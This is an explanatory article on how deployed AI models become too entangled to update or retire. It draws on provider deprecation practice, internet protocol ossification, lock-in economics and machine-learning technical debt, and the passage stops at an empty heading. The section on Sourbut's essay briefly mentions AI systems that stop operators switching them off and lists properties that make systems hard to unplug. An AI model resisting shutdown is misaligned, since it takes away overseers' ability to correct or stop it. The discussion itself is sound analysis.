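# Ossification of Deployed AI Systems: When a Model Becomes Too Entangled to Update or Retire

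## What it means for a deployed model to be frozen in practice

Ossification is the growth of dependence on a deployed AI system until changing or removing it is impractical, though still technically possible. The word originally described soft tissue turning to bone, and network engineers have long used it for internet protocols that have become very hard to change. An AI model has ossified when its owner can still turn it off, but so much software and so many people and procedures rely on it that doing so would cause more damage than the owner will accept.

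A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that training produces and a computer needs to run the system. The main examples here are large language models, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Deploying a model means making it available for real use. How a company deploys a model largely determines who can change it later and who will notice the change.

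### How a model reaches its users

Most companies that build on a commercial model never hold its weights. The provider runs the model on its own servers, and customers' software sends requests to it over the internet through an API. Each request names a model and includes some text, and the software receives a reply. *When the Model Retires* (2026), a study of what open-source applications do when their model disappears, describes this as the dominant arrangement for applications in real use. The study treats the hosted model as a dependency, an outside component that a program needs to work. An old copy of an ordinary dependency, such as a code library, can keep working for years on the customer's own machine, but a hosted model works only while the provider runs it.

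Most people use a model inside a product and never see its name. They may be using several models at once. *AI Assurance* (2026), a guide to testing AI systems in businesses, gives the example of a single question that passes through a safety check, a step that classifies what the user wants, a step that rewrites the question, the generation of an answer from retrieved documents, and a final formatting step. Each step can be a separate request to a model, and the company has to test each one again when the model changes. Sometimes the company gets the model through another company instead of its developer. Amazon and Google both offer Anthropic's Claude models through their own cloud platforms, and according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, those platforms set their own retirement dates, so a model can be retired on one platform and still available on another.

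A developer can also lose the ability to remove a model by publishing its weights. Anyone can then download, keep and run a copy, and although the developer can later release something better, it cannot recall the copies already out. This is true from the first day, whether or not anybody depends on the model. Ossification is different because the developer still has the power to remove the model but is no longer free in practice to use it.

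### Names that stay put and names that move

A customer's software can request a model by snapshot or by alias. A snapshot is a fixed, dated version. An alias is a name that the provider can point at a newer version without the customer changing anything. OpenAI explained in a 2023 blog post that it offers both because a new version may be better on most measures but worse at some tasks, so customers may prefer to stay on the version they have tested. A customer quotes the post in the forum thread *Realtime floating tag does not point to the newest model*.

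Providers often point aliases to different models. Google says its "latest" names are "hot-swapped" with every new release, with two weeks' notice by email if the change is likely to break things. Its release notes show the name `gemini-flash-latest` moving to one model on January 21, 2026 and to another by May 19. Software that used the name got a different model each time without any change to its code. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists updates to `chat-latest`, which tracks the model in ChatGPT, in June, August, October and November 2026. OpenAI recommends other models for production work.

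A model's name doesn't reliably show whether it is an alias or a snapshot. In Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias for a dated snapshot, while the similar-looking `claude-sonnet-4-6` is itself a snapshot. Anthropic says it is a common misconception that the newer names move between snapshots. OpenAI's names can cause similar trouble. In the forum thread *Clarification needed*, a company that runs its product on a dated snapshot of GPT-5 mini asks whether the undated name will still work after OpenAI retires the snapshot.

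A snapshot's behaviour can change even when its name does not. Anthropic promises that the weights behind a model name stay the same, but the router that directs requests, the safety classifiers and the logic that picks each next word can change, which sometimes causes small differences in behaviour. On September 25, 2026, OpenAI fixed a bug in the way GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna read images. It kept the names and advised customers who send images to rerun their tests. Google went further on October 8, when it began sending every request for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash, so a name that customers had chosen for its stability became an alias. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), which proposes checks for customers to run before they accept a new version, warns that a hosted model's behaviour can drift without a formal version change.

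### Update, deprecation, retirement

An update changes the model that a name refers to, so requests still succeed but the answers may differ. A deprecation is an announcement that a model will be withdrawn on a stated date, and the model runs as before until then. Retirement is the withdrawal, after which requests fail. Anthropic, for example, announced on June 5, 2026 that it would retire Claude Opus 4.1, and did so on August 5. According to Google's *model versions*, requests for a retired model typically return a "404" error, the same code a browser shows for a missing web page.

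Companies use slightly different terms for retiring a model. OpenAI's *Deprecations* uses "deprecation" for the whole process and "shut down" or "sunset" for its end. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have a "legacy" stage for models that get no further updates and will probably be retired next. Promised notice ranges from about two weeks to six months, depending on the provider and the kind of model.

*When the Model Retires* treats silent change and disappearance as complementary failures, but customers notice one much sooner than the other. A retired model returns an error that somebody will probably see the same day. A silently updated model keeps answering, and a customer who isn't testing may take weeks to notice that the answers have got worse.

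Some decisions fall between these categories. On September 18, 2026, Google closed its Gemini 2.5 models to new users and kept them running "until further notice" for people who had already used them. Google said the models were not deprecated and that it aimed to keep enough capacity for "ongoing legacy workflows" as well as new applications. The early stage of ossification may look like this from outside, with a company keeping an old model running for those who built on it. But this case is weak evidence, because nothing in the announcement suggests that Google would have found it hard to withdraw the models.

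### Three questions to ask of a model

"Frozen" can mean that a deployed model's interface (the form that requests and replies must take) cannot change, that its behaviour (what it does with a given request) cannot change, or that the provider cannot remove it. A model is ossified to the extent that the provider could technically make any of these changes but cannot do so in practice.

Interfaces to hosted models change quickly in 2026. Google announced a new format for one of its APIs on May 6, made it the default on May 26, and planned to drop the old one on June 8. Anthropic removed three settings that control how random a model's output is, and requests that include them under the newest version of its API now return an error. OpenAI shut down its Assistants API on August 26, a year after telling customers it would.

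Providers can easily change a model's behaviour, but the change is difficult for customers, who have written their instructions around the old behaviour. *AI Assurance* calls such instructions a "behavioural specification", which a different model may interpret differently. Providers also routinely remove models, sometimes without offering a replacement. When OpenAI announced in March 2026 that its video model Sora 2 would leave the API in September, it left the column for a recommended replacement blank.

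The answers can differ for the same model. In the Gemini 3.7 Flash case, Google withdrew the model and the behaviour could change, but the old name still worked. The answers also depend on whether the provider or a customer is asking, since a change that takes the provider an afternoon can take a customer months. There is no agreed threshold for "impractical" for either of them. For any particular model, it is useful to ask how much a change would cost, how long it would take, and who would pay.

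### One model, or AI for the task

The company in *Clarification needed* uses GPT-5 mini to sort large volumes of text into categories. It is complaining about price, because it expects to have to move to a more expensive model. Nothing in the complaint suggests that only GPT-5 mini can do the sorting. The company depends on one particular model, and it can end that dependence by switching to another, which would take some money and testing.

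Dependence on AI for the task is separate from dependence on a particular model. If the same company has let go of the staff who once sorted the text by hand, it can swap models every six months and still depend on AI as much as before. That dependence ends only when the company gives up the task or has a fallback, meaning people or a different kind of system that can do the work. Being able to swap models easily might even deepen the dependence, because a company that has never had a gap in service has little reason to keep a fallback.

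Evidence about whether a single model is frozen is easy to confuse with evidence about whether organisations depend on AI in general. *AI Assurance* puts the working life of a hosted model at twelve to eighteen months from general release. That is a good reason to doubt that single models freeze, but it tells us very little about whether the organisations that use them could do without AI. The distinction also matters for safety, because replacing a model fixes a fault peculiar to that model but not one that every available replacement shares.

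### The Collingridge dilemma

The worry that a technology will become hard to change before anyone knows what is wrong with it is much older than language models. David Collingridge, of Aston University's Technology Policy Unit, described the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). To avoid a technology's harms, people must know about them and be able to change the technology. Early on, the technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify changing it. Collingridge wrote that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

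Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908, changing its design or use would have been simple, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution or the problems with leaded petrol. In the retelling in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996), other technologies had developed around the car by the time those problems were obvious, so changing one technology meant changing many others. Collingridge called this entrenchment. Ossification is much the same idea, applied to a single deployed system.

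Collingridge had little faith in better prediction and focused on keeping decisions "corrigible", meaning that mistakes can be discovered and corrected quickly and cheaply. Collingridge called the cost of applying a remedy the control cost. Genus and Stirling list the warning signs that Collingridge drew from cases such as nuclear power and the US space shuttle: long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure. A hosted model depends on expensive, specialised data centres, but its lead time can be very short. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on August 13, 2026 and replaced it eight weeks later. By Collingridge's standard, a single hosted model is fairly corrigible, and the dilemma applies more strongly to the practice of giving a task to AI at all.

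Croy mainly objects that corrigibility costs money, and that people who cannot predict harms cannot say how much to spend on it. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution, nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring it either. Croy also thinks the dilemma leaves out intermediate cases, which include most technologies. An electric car in 1990 was new, but people could forecast its effects far better than those of the first cars. *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) similarly identifies assumptions about timing, knowledge and power behind the dilemma, and questions whether they still hold. *Social Control of Technological Risks* states the dilemma more cautiously, describing the conditions for knowing about a risk and the conditions for controlling it as "often in tension".

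Language models seem to belong in Croy's middle. A new model resembles its predecessors, so its provider can look for known faults before release. But the provider cannot test in advance what customers will build around the model, and the control cost comes from what they build.

### Dependence among the ways a system resists unplugging

Oliver Sourbut's essay *Can’t we just unplug it?* grew out of a visit to the British foreign ministry, where officials wanted to know whether, if AI became too dangerous, one could simply unplug it. Sourbut replied with six properties that make this hard for any system:

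- Rapidity: the system gains power faster than anyone can react, as a flash flood does.
- Imperceptibility: nobody notices the power or the harm until too late, as with a hidden reservoir of disease.
- Robustness: there is no single point at which to cut the system off. The internet is an example.
- Dependence: other valuable things rest on the system, as they do on large banks or telephone networks, and removing it would damage them.
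- Defence: the system can strike back, or deter people from trying, as an army can.
- Expansionism: the system copies itself, spreads or grows, like an invasive species.

These properties come in degrees, and any one is sufficient if it is strong enough. Ossification is the fourth property, dependence, though the others can add to it. Under expansionism, Sourbut points out that software is easy to copy and that people are liable to copy AI systems themselves, as happens when a developer publishes a model's weights.

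Sourbut argues that dependence makes a system harder to unplug in two ways. Unplugging it would damage everything that relies on it, which makes unplugging a worse choice even for someone who wants to do it. The people who value those things, whether as a livelihood or perhaps only a comfort, also have a reason to oppose the removal. Asking "can we unplug it?" therefore raises the question of who "we" are. Sourbut compares this to the politics of climate change and energy, where agreement is hard to reach even though the risk is relatively clear, and expects agreement to be harder still where the risk is ambiguous.

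None of this requires the AI to do anything. Much of the writing on shutdown concerns a system that prevents its operators from switching it off because it can pursue its task better while running, but Sourbut treats that as a separate problem. In the discussion under *Can't we just unplug it?* on the forum LessWrong, Sourbut adds that dependence is a relation between the system and the society around it, not a capability of the system, and that human activity can produce it by accident or on purpose. A model with no goals and no knowledge of its own situation can become as hard to remove as a telephone network, for the same reasons. Sourbut expects dependence to create the first real obstacles to unplugging AI, with emotional attachment perhaps as strong a force as economic need. Sourbut suggests avoiding reliance on capable systems that are still unproven, or planning in advance how to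 soften the harm of shutting one down.

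## How internet protocols became hard to change, and how far AI models resemble them

A protocol is a set of rules for the messages that computers send one another. Its designers can publish a new version at any time, but it is useless until other people's machines accept it, and on the internet those machines have millions of owners. Engineers have run into this problem repeatedly and measured what went wrong, so protocols show well how ossification works. AI models resemble protocols in some ways, but the most important difference, for most hosted models, is who can decide to end the old version.

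### TLS 1.3

Transport Layer Security, or TLS, encrypts the traffic between a web browser and a website. Its designers knew they would have to replace it from time to time, so they built in a simple way to do it. When a browser connects, it sends the number of the newest version it supports, and the server replies with the newest version that both support. The numbering carries on from an older protocol, SSL 3, so TLS 1.0 is 3.1 and TLS 1.2 is 3.3. If a browser offers 3.3 to a server that only has TLS 1.0, the server should reply 3.1, and the two continue with TLS 1.0. The rule also covers versions that don't exist yet, so a TLS 1.2 server that receives 3.8 should reply 3.3.

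Some servers closed the connection instead. *Why TLS 1.3 isn't in browsers yet* (2017), from Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, describes how this bug came to light when browsers began to offer TLS 1.2. Until then it had caused no harm, because a server with the bug behaved exactly like one without it as long as no browser sent a higher version number.

To avoid breaking websites, browser makers had the browser retry with an older protocol version whenever a connection failed. This was slow and turned out to be dangerous. A browser cannot tell whether a faulty server or an attacker caused a failure, so an attacker could fake failures until both sides fell back to SSL 3. In October 2014 Bodo Möller published POODLE, an attack that reveals data encrypted under SSL 3. Browsers dropped SSL 3 at once. Firefox stopped retrying with older versions in 2015, and Chrome did the same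 in 2016.

By then the designers of TLS 1.3 assumed that server owners had learned to handle new version numbers. They numbered the new version 3.4, and internet scans found a failure rate of over 3% in many measurements. David Benjamin proposed keeping the version number in the browser's opening message at 3.3, the number for TLS 1.2. The real list of versions would go in an extension, an optional field that most servers correctly ignored if they did not recognise it. Servers mostly accepted this.

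Then, in February 2017, Chrome and Firefox switched on TLS 1.3 for some of their users, and connections failed again. For some people, TLS 1.3 failed on every website they tried. The cause was middleboxes, devices that inspect or filter traffic between the browser and the server, for example in an office network. In Chrome's test with Gmail, 98.3% of TLS 1.2 connections succeeded, compared with 92.3% of TLS 1.3 connections. The gap was smaller in Firefox's test with Cloudflare, 97.8% against 96.1%. According to Cloudflare, middlebox makers often test their devices against the traffic they see on the network. All the TLS traffic they had seen contained fields left over from SSL 3, such as a session identifier and a compression setting. TLS 1.3 had removed these fields, which some middleboxes treated as essential.

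Kyle Nekritz of Facebook suggested making TLS 1.3 look like TLS 1.2 to the middleboxes, so the designers put the old fields back. In Chrome's next experiment, the disguised version succeeded 98.8% of the time, against 98.6% for TLS 1.2. In Firefox, the rates were 98.37% and 98.42%. *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (Rescorla, 2026), the current standard, still uses the disguise. It keeps the list of versions in an extension and has an appendix on a "middlebox compatibility mode". It also forbids TLS 1.0 and 1.1, so old versions of TLS are eventually retired, but the outward form of TLS 1.2 has stayed in use after it stopped being needed.

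Just 3% of servers could hold up everyone else because a browser maker that switched on TLS 1.3 would have had users complaining about websites that failed in its browser but worked in a rival's. *Long-Term Viability of Protocol Extension Mechanisms* (Thomson and Pauly, 2021), an Internet Architecture Board document, makes the general point that developers are much less likely to adopt a change if it makes their product less reliable than others, even in rare cases. Its starkest example is TCP Fast Open, a quicker way to start connections under TCP, the protocol that has long carried most web traffic. TCP Fast Open could not be deployed even though very few network paths rejected it.

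### GREASE and QUIC

Adam Langley, a cryptographer, compared the version number in TLS to a door hinge that rusts because nobody opens the door. Thomson and Pauly find that, across the internet's protocols, the mechanisms that fail most often are the ones nobody uses. Regular use seems to matter more than careful design in keeping a mechanism working. The field in which a browser names the website it wants can in principle hold several types of name, but only domain names ever came into use, and engineers have given up hope of adding another type. By contrast, people add new header fields to email all the time, so mail software has to cope with fields it has never seen, and new ones cause little trouble.

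GREASE, described in *Applying Generate Random Extensions And Sustain Extensibility (GREASE) to TLS Extensibility* (Benjamin, 2020), is a way of faking that use. TLS reserves some values, such as 0x0A0A and 0x1A1A, that will never mean anything. A browser picks one or more at random and adds them to the lists of options it sends. A correct server ignores them. A server that cannot tolerate unknown values fails straight away, when its developers can still fix it easily, instead of years later when somebody needs a new value. The reserved values are spread out so that programmers are less tempted to write a special rule for skipping them. Benjamin also warns against varying them too much from one connection to the next, because if connections fail only now and then, the browser will retry automatically and hide the bug.

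Thomson and Pauly call GREASE superficial because it exercises only a small part of what a real change would need, and it would not have worked on the old version number. Cloudflare gives an example of a problem that GREASE's meaningless values would not have revealed. A software library from the company RSA had used extension number 40 for an experiment, and TLS 1.3 later used the same number for an essential part of its key exchange. Some printers still contained the library in 2017 and could not handle TLS 1.3.

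QUIC, which Google first deployed in 2014, encrypts most of the control information in each packet so that middleboxes cannot read it and come to depend on it. It does much the same job as TCP and TLS together but runs on top of UDP, a very simple older protocol, because middleboxes tend to block any transport protocol they do not recognise. *QUIC as a solution to protocol ossification* (Corbet, 2018) reports a talk in which Jana Iyengar of Google called encryption the only defence against ossification by middleboxes. A few fields had to stay readable, and one of them, a byte of flags, soon ossified. A middlebox vendor had built assumptions about that byte into its devices, which dropped packets as soon as a new flag was set.

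One commenter on Corbet's article objected that network owners often have good reasons to inspect their traffic, and that QUIC takes control away from them and gives it to Google, which writes the browser and runs the servers. The objection has some merit. An office firewall is a downstream dependency like any other, and encryption keeps the protocol easy to change partly by limiting what the firewall can read.

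### IPv6

The Internet Protocol (IP) gives devices addresses and carries packets of data between them. The ARPANET, the research network from which the internet grew, at first had room for only 256 addresses. On January 1, 1983, its operators successfully switched from IP's predecessor to a new protocol by shutting down and restarting every node. Engineers call such a day a flag day. The new protocol included what is now IPv4, which has about 4.3 billion addresses. Huston (2026), in *IPv6*, remarks that this looked like enough at the time.

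By 1990, IPv4 clearly did not have enough addresses. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's standards, chose a successor in 1994 and published the first specification of IPv6 in December 1995. IPv6 has vastly more addresses than IPv4 but few other changes. According to APNIC Labs' *Ossification and the Internet*, the internet then had roughly 4.8 million connected devices, and asking them all to support a second protocol did not seem impossible.

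A machine with only IPv4 cannot communicate directly with a machine with only IPv6, because the longer IPv6 address does not fit in the IPv4 address field. Anyone who adopts IPv6 therefore has to keep IPv4 as well, an arrangement called dual running or dual stack. The plan was for everyone to add IPv6 while there were still IPv4 addresses to spare, and then drop IPv4. But nobody can safely drop IPv4 until nearly everybody else has added IPv6, so early adopters pay to run two protocols and get very little benefit.

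*The IPv6 transition* (2024), from APNIC, the registry that allocates internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region, describes how software makers and internet providers waited for each other to adopt IPv6. Application developers saw no point in supporting it before operating systems did, operating system makers had no reason to support it before internet providers did, and providers had no reason to offer something that no software used. The operating system makers eventually went first, which may have made things worse. Computers running their systems had to wrap IPv6 packets inside IPv4 ones to reach each other, and some 40% of connection attempts failed with one such method, which gave IPv6 a bad reputation. The central pool of IPv4 addresses ran out at the start of 2011. IPv6 adoption then rose from 0.5% in 2012 to 17.4% at the start of 2018.

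Meanwhile the internet kept growing on IPv4, mainly through network address translation (NAT), which lets many devices share one public address. A home router can serve every phone and laptop in the house by giving each connection a different port number, which it uses to send replies to the right device. In 2024 some 20 billion devices shared about 3 billion IPv4 addresses. A provider could install NAT on its own and benefit immediately, whereas the benefit of IPv6 depended on whether others adopted it too. The price of an IPv4 address shows how far NAT had eased the shortage. It rose quickly in 2021, then fell back to between $26 and $42 in 2024, and APNIC sees no sign of a scarcity premium in those prices.

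The figures for IPv6 use in 2026 depend on what one counts. *18 Years Later, IPv6 Reaches Majority* (Ford, 2026) reports that the share of Google's users who reached it over IPv6 passed half for the first time on March 28, at 50.10%, up from 49.56% the previous June. *Google hits 50% IPv6* (APNIC, 2026) puts the share of all internet users who can use IPv6 at 42% in April, after weighting each country by its number of users. Bush (2026), in *More than half of google traffic is now ipv6*, objects that IPv6 makes up only about 10% of the traffic at a large exchange in Seattle, where networks connect to one another. But a commenter on APNIC's article points out that exchanges miss a lot of video, which the big companies serve from copies inside internet providers' own networks.

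Adoption also varies widely by country. Ford gives 73% for France, 72% for India, 10% for Spain and 4% for Egypt. Brazil reached 60% on October 28, 2026, according to Telecompaper's *Brazil achieves milestone as 60% of internet users adopt IPv6*. *我国IPv6活跃用户数达8.69亿* (宫, 2026) reports that in China, where the government sets targets, 77.38% of internet users were on IPv6 by December 2025, but IPv6 carried only 34.55% of traffic in June 2026. A government can apparently connect people to IPv6 much faster than it can move their traffic onto it.

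In 2024 APNIC projected that the transition to IPv6 would finish in late 2045 if the recent trend continued in a straight line. It asked what had "gone very wrong" and concluded that addresses matter less to the internet than they once did. In 2026 APNIC published a more positive account, in which providers that had invested in IPv4 reasonably wanted a return on it, while newcomers such as Reliance Jio in India found it cheaper to build on IPv6 from the start. That account fits India but explains less about France, which has many old networks and the highest IPv6 share on Ford's list.

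### The economics of an installed base

APNIC Labs argues that networks become harder to change as they grow because changing each part costs something. The total cost rises with the number of parts, so a change must bring a larger benefit to be worthwhile. This explanation is incomplete, because the benefit of a better network usually grows with its size too. Whether a change happens also depends on who pays for it and when.

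The economists Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner studied this problem in *Installed Base and Compatibility* (1986). When a new technology is incompatible with one that many people already use, the people who switch early suffer most from the incompatibility, so a better technology can fail to spread. Farrell and Saloner called this excess inertia.

Suppose 100 people each use one of two standards. Each user of the old standard gets a benefit of 2 + 0.1n, and each user of the new one gets 5 + 0.1n, where n is the number of people using the same standard. The new standard is therefore better by 3 for any given number of users. If 90 people use the old standard and 10 use the new one, each user of the old standard gets 2 + 9 = 11. A person who switches alone becomes the eleventh user of the new standard and gets only 5 + 1.1 = 6.1. If all 100 people used the new standard, each would get 15, so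 everyone would be better off, but nobody on the old standard has a reason to switch first.

| People already on the new standard | Staying pays | Moving alone pays |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11.0 | 6.1 |
| 34 | 8.6 | 8.5 |
| 35 | 8.5 | 8.6 |
| 99 | 2.1 | 15.0 |

Once 35 people have moved, each further person gains by moving, so the rest follow without encouragement. Getting from 10 to 35 requires 25 people to move at a loss. Paying each of them just enough to cover the loss at the moment of moving would cost 62.5 in total, and once everyone had moved, the 100 users together would be better off by 450. Anyone who could organise the move and collect the gains would profit, but nobody on the internet can do both.

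W. Brian Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) adds that small early accidents can decide which technology becomes widely adopted, and that the winner need not be the better one. In the example above, either standard is stable once nearly everyone uses it, so which one people end up with depends on where they started.

IPv6 was harder to adopt than the new standard in the example because it was no faster and no more secure than IPv4, so its advantage to any one user was much closer to 0 than to 3. If a new standard has no advantage, half of the users must already be on it before another user gains by switching. Running both protocols reduces the penalty for switching early, because an adopter can still reach everyone on IPv4. But it also leaves IPv4 in place for everyone who hasn't switched, and NAT kept making IPv4 more useful than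 its designers had expected.

### What one owner changes

Huston says the transition has been slow because nobody controls the internet. A flag day is impossible now, though it was possible in 1983 because a small community ran the network. A provider that hosts a model can have a flag day whenever it likes. When Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4.1 on August 5, 2026, no customer had to wait to see what the others would do. In the example above, this would cut the value of the old standard to zero for all 90 of its users on the same day. They may be annoyed, and some may go to a competitor, but none would have to stay on the old standard because the others were still using it.

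QUIC offers a test of this because it began as a protocol with one owner. Its use grew slowly during 2015, then fell to zero in December. According to Corbet, someone had found a bug that could send some requests unencrypted, and QUIC was shut down until the bug could be fixed. This was possible because Google controlled both the servers and the browser, and because the browser could go back to TCP. So the difference between IP and a hosted model depends on how many parties have to agree and whether anything else can do the job in the meantime, much more than on one being a protocol and the other an AI.

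Some cases fall in between. In 2019 the people who maintain DNS, the internet's naming system, removed a workaround for faulty servers on a coordinated date, known as a flag day. Thomson and Pauly say the change worked, though it took enormous coordination and cut off a small number of servers. Concentration similarly helps the adoption of IPv6. More than half of measured website hosts now offer it, and CircleID's *IPv6 Growth Remains Concentrated Among Major Infrastructure Providers* attributes much of that to a few large platforms.

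Hosted models also differ from IP in where their value comes from. IP is valuable to one person almost entirely because other people use it. A company that sorts text with GPT-5 mini gets little from other companies using the same model, apart from some shared advice and tools. In the example's terms, 0.1n is close to zero, and the cost of rewriting and testing its own software keeps the company on the old model. If the old model is worth 2 to the company, the new one is worth 5 and moving costs 4, it stays. If somebody cuts the cost of moving to 2, it moves, whatever other companies do. This problem is easier than moving to IPv6 because customers can solve it one at a time.

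A provider can also save money by retiring an old hosted model, which keeps using computers that could be running a newer one. IPv4 has no central machine that anyone could switch off for a similar saving.

AI models resemble internet protocols more closely in how dependence forms. Middlebox makers relied on what TLS traffic looked like rather than on what the specification allowed, and customers of a model do much the same with its answers. The customers have a better excuse, because TLS had a specification, while nobody has fully documented what a language model will do with a given request. Some of the remedies are also alike. When Google sent requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash, it kept the outward form and replaced what was behind it, similar to what TLS 1.3 did. But the middleboxes only checked the form. Customers who rely on the content of a model's answers can still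 run into problems, and there is no equivalent of the browser to measure how often that happens.

Encryption has no useful counterpart for AI models. It works against middleboxes because they are not meant to read the message, but a customer has to read a model's reply to use it. Thomson and Pauly note that even in ordinary protocols the authorised participants cause most of the problems, and encryption cannot shut them out. A closer counterpart exists for GREASE, which would be to deliberately vary a model's behaviour.

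### Where AI comes closer to IP

Some parts of AI have no single owner who can set a date. Open-weight models are one example, because nobody can recall the copies. Agent protocols are probably a better match for IP. AI agents carry out tasks by using other software, and they need an agreed way to do so. In November 2024 Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol, a common set of messages through which AI applications can use outside tools and data. The protocol's value does depend on how many others use it, as in the example of the 100 users, and no company can update all the software that other people have written for it.

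The protocol's first specification had clients and servers agree on a version in a way close to the scheme that failed in TLS. The client proposed a version, and the server replied with the same version or another that it supported. But the protocol's maintainers published three new versions in 2025 alone, which gives it an advantage over TLS. If regular use keeps a mechanism working, frequent change should expose faulty software early. The risk would grow if the protocol became successful and stable and then went years without a new version.

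Shared data formats can become hard to change in the same way. Many companies and open-source projects have copied the format of requests to OpenAI's chat models so that software written for those models also works with their own. Even if OpenAI stopped accepting the format on its own servers, it couldn't make anyone else stop.

In all these cases except open weights, though, the interface is the part that might freeze, and that can make the models behind it easier to replace. If ten providers accept the same request format, a customer can try another model by changing the model name and the API address. The customer may still have to revise its prompts, but not the surrounding code.

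### Building on the frozen layer

This is one reason to think that ossification isn't always worth fighting. APNIC Labs calls it the "inevitable price of a technology's success in the market". The article begins with the telephone network, which engineers had built for the human voice. For a couple of decades, the market for internet services was too small to justify rebuilding the network for computers. People sent data over it anyway, using fax machines and modems, and the internet grew on top of it. Eventually the demand for data exceeded the telephone network's capacity, and engineers built a new kind of network that bypassed it.

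On this view, people should leave a widely used layer alone and build new things on top of it, as QUIC does with UDP. Huston thinks something similar has happened to IP addresses, because services now find each other mainly by name and it matters less whether the address underneath is IPv4 or IPv6. A stable layer also helps the people who build on it, who don't want to rewrite their software every year.

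The same APNIC Labs article also discusses BGP, the protocol networks use to share which addresses they can reach. It dates from the late 1980s and has well-known security weaknesses, which people have been trying to fix for almost as long as it has existed. A network can announce addresses that belong to someone else and so divert their traffic. Security measures can mark an announcement as genuine, but an unmarked announcement is suspicious only if almost everyone else marks theirs, and most operators don't want to pay for a benefit that depends on everybody else. Operators have also largely ignored advice from over twenty years ago to block packets with false return addresses, which attackers use to flood websites.

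Building on a frozen layer works well when people can fix its faults in the layers above. TLS, for example, adds the secrecy that IP lacks without changing IP. It works badly when the upper layers have to trust the faulty part, as with BGP. A shared request format for AI models looks like the easier case, because its job is narrow and programmers can check that it works. A model that people have built on for years is harder to classify. Code around the model can catch a reply in the wrong format and ask again, but it is much less likely to catch subtly bad advice in the right format.

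## How software comes to depend on a model's exact behaviour

Customers of an AI model, like the makers of middleboxes, come to rely on behaviour that nobody promised them. Google engineers described the main ways this happens several years before ChatGPT, in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015). The paper argues that teams can launch a machine-learning system quickly and cheaply but then find it difficult and expensive to maintain. "Technical debt" is the programmer Ward Cunningham's term for the extra work that moving fast creates later.

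Programmers normally limit this debt by giving each component a clearly stated job, so they can change one without disturbing the rest. Sculley and colleagues think machine learning undermines this, because people use it precisely when they can't write the behaviour they want as rules. Their examples are predictive systems, such as spam filters, and mostly concern teams that train their own models. A hosted language model does many jobs for many companies, so some of their points apply directly today and others need restating.

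### Entanglement

Suppose a spam filter combines fifty signals about each email. If one signal changes and the team retrains the filter, the weights on the other forty-nine may change too. Sculley and colleagues call this the CACE principle, "Changing Anything Changes Everything", and extend it to training settings, the choice of data and almost any other adjustment.

Splitting the work among several models doesn't always help, because improving one model can make the whole system worse. Suppose three filters vote on ten emails. Each is wrong about two of them, but no two filters are wrong about the same email, so the majority is always right. An engineer then improves the first filter so that it makes only one mistake, but on an email that the second filter also gets wrong. The majority is now wrong about that email.

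Customers of a hosted model don't train it, so for them entanglement mostly happens inside the prompt, where any instruction can affect any part of the answer. A harmless example from Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* is that removing formatting symbols from a prompt can reduce the formatting in the reply. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* warns that repeating an instruction such as "ask first" can make the model request approval for safe steps it should take without asking. In a sample of OpenAI's internal tests of coding agents, shorter standing instructions raised scores by roughly 10–15% and cut the amount of text the model processed by 41–66%. OpenAI recommends removing one group of instructions at a time and rerunning the same tests, which makes sense if nobody can predict what a given instruction does.

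The provider has the same problem on a larger scale. The same weights produce a model's tone, code and refusals, so retraining the model to improve one of these may change the others.

### Correction cascades

A team often has a model that almost does what it needs, and the quickest fix is to add a small correction to its output. Suppose a bank uses a provider's model to estimate the risk that a borrower will default. For one group of borrowers, the true risk is 0.30, but the model's estimate is 0.20. The bank cannot retrain the model, so it adds 0.10 to the estimate.

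Later the provider fixes the fault. The model now outputs 0.30, and the bank's system outputs 0.40. If the bank refuses loans when the risk is above 0.35, the fix will cause it to start wrongly rejecting these borrowers.

| | Bank keeps its correction | Bank removes its correction |
|---|---|---|
| Model says 0.20 | 0.30 (right) | 0.20 (too low) |
| Model says 0.30 | 0.40 (too high) | 0.30 (right) |

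Neither side can act alone without making the result worse. Sculley and colleagues call this an "improvement deadlock", and it becomes harder to resolve when other teams add their own corrections. Two parties could solve it by agreeing to make their changes on the same date. A provider with thousands of customers can't do that, because some will have made no correction and others a different one. A bank that multiplied the estimate by 1.5, for example, would get 0.45 after the repair. Snapshots help because they let each customer remove its correction when it moves to the repaired model.

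It would also help to update the correction regularly. Sculley and colleagues describe systems that relearn their decision thresholds from fresh data, so nobody has to reset them by hand. If the bank kept adjusting its correction by comparing its estimates with actual defaults, the correction would shrink to zero after the repair, although the bank might have to wait months to see which loans went unpaid.

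Correction cascades work much the same way with language models, except that customers now write most of the corrections in plain English. Some customers found that earlier Claude models used tools too rarely, so they wrote instructions such as "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool when...". Anthropic warns that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 respond more strongly to such instructions and may now use the tool too often. Claude Opus 5 checks its own work well without a reminder, and old reminders can make it check too much. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* adds that instructions developed for earlier models are often too prescriptive and can lower the quality of the output.

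OpenAI's customers may also need to revise their prompts when they change models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* advises against carrying over every instruction from an older prompt, because earlier models needed more help to stay on track. GPT-5.6 is more concise than GPT-5.5, so an old "Be concise" instruction could make its answers too short. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* describes that model as tending towards detailed, heavily formatted answers, so a customer who deleted the instruction for GPT-5.6 may have to put it back.

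The bank knows that its 0.10 is a correction, but in a long prompt it can be hard to tell which sentences describe what the product needs and which work around a fault in an old model. OpenAI suggests keeping examples and style guidance that serve either purpose, but that only works if somebody recorded why each one was added. Anthropic now publishes nine prompting guides for its current models, which suggests that much of this work is specific to one model.

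### Undeclared consumers

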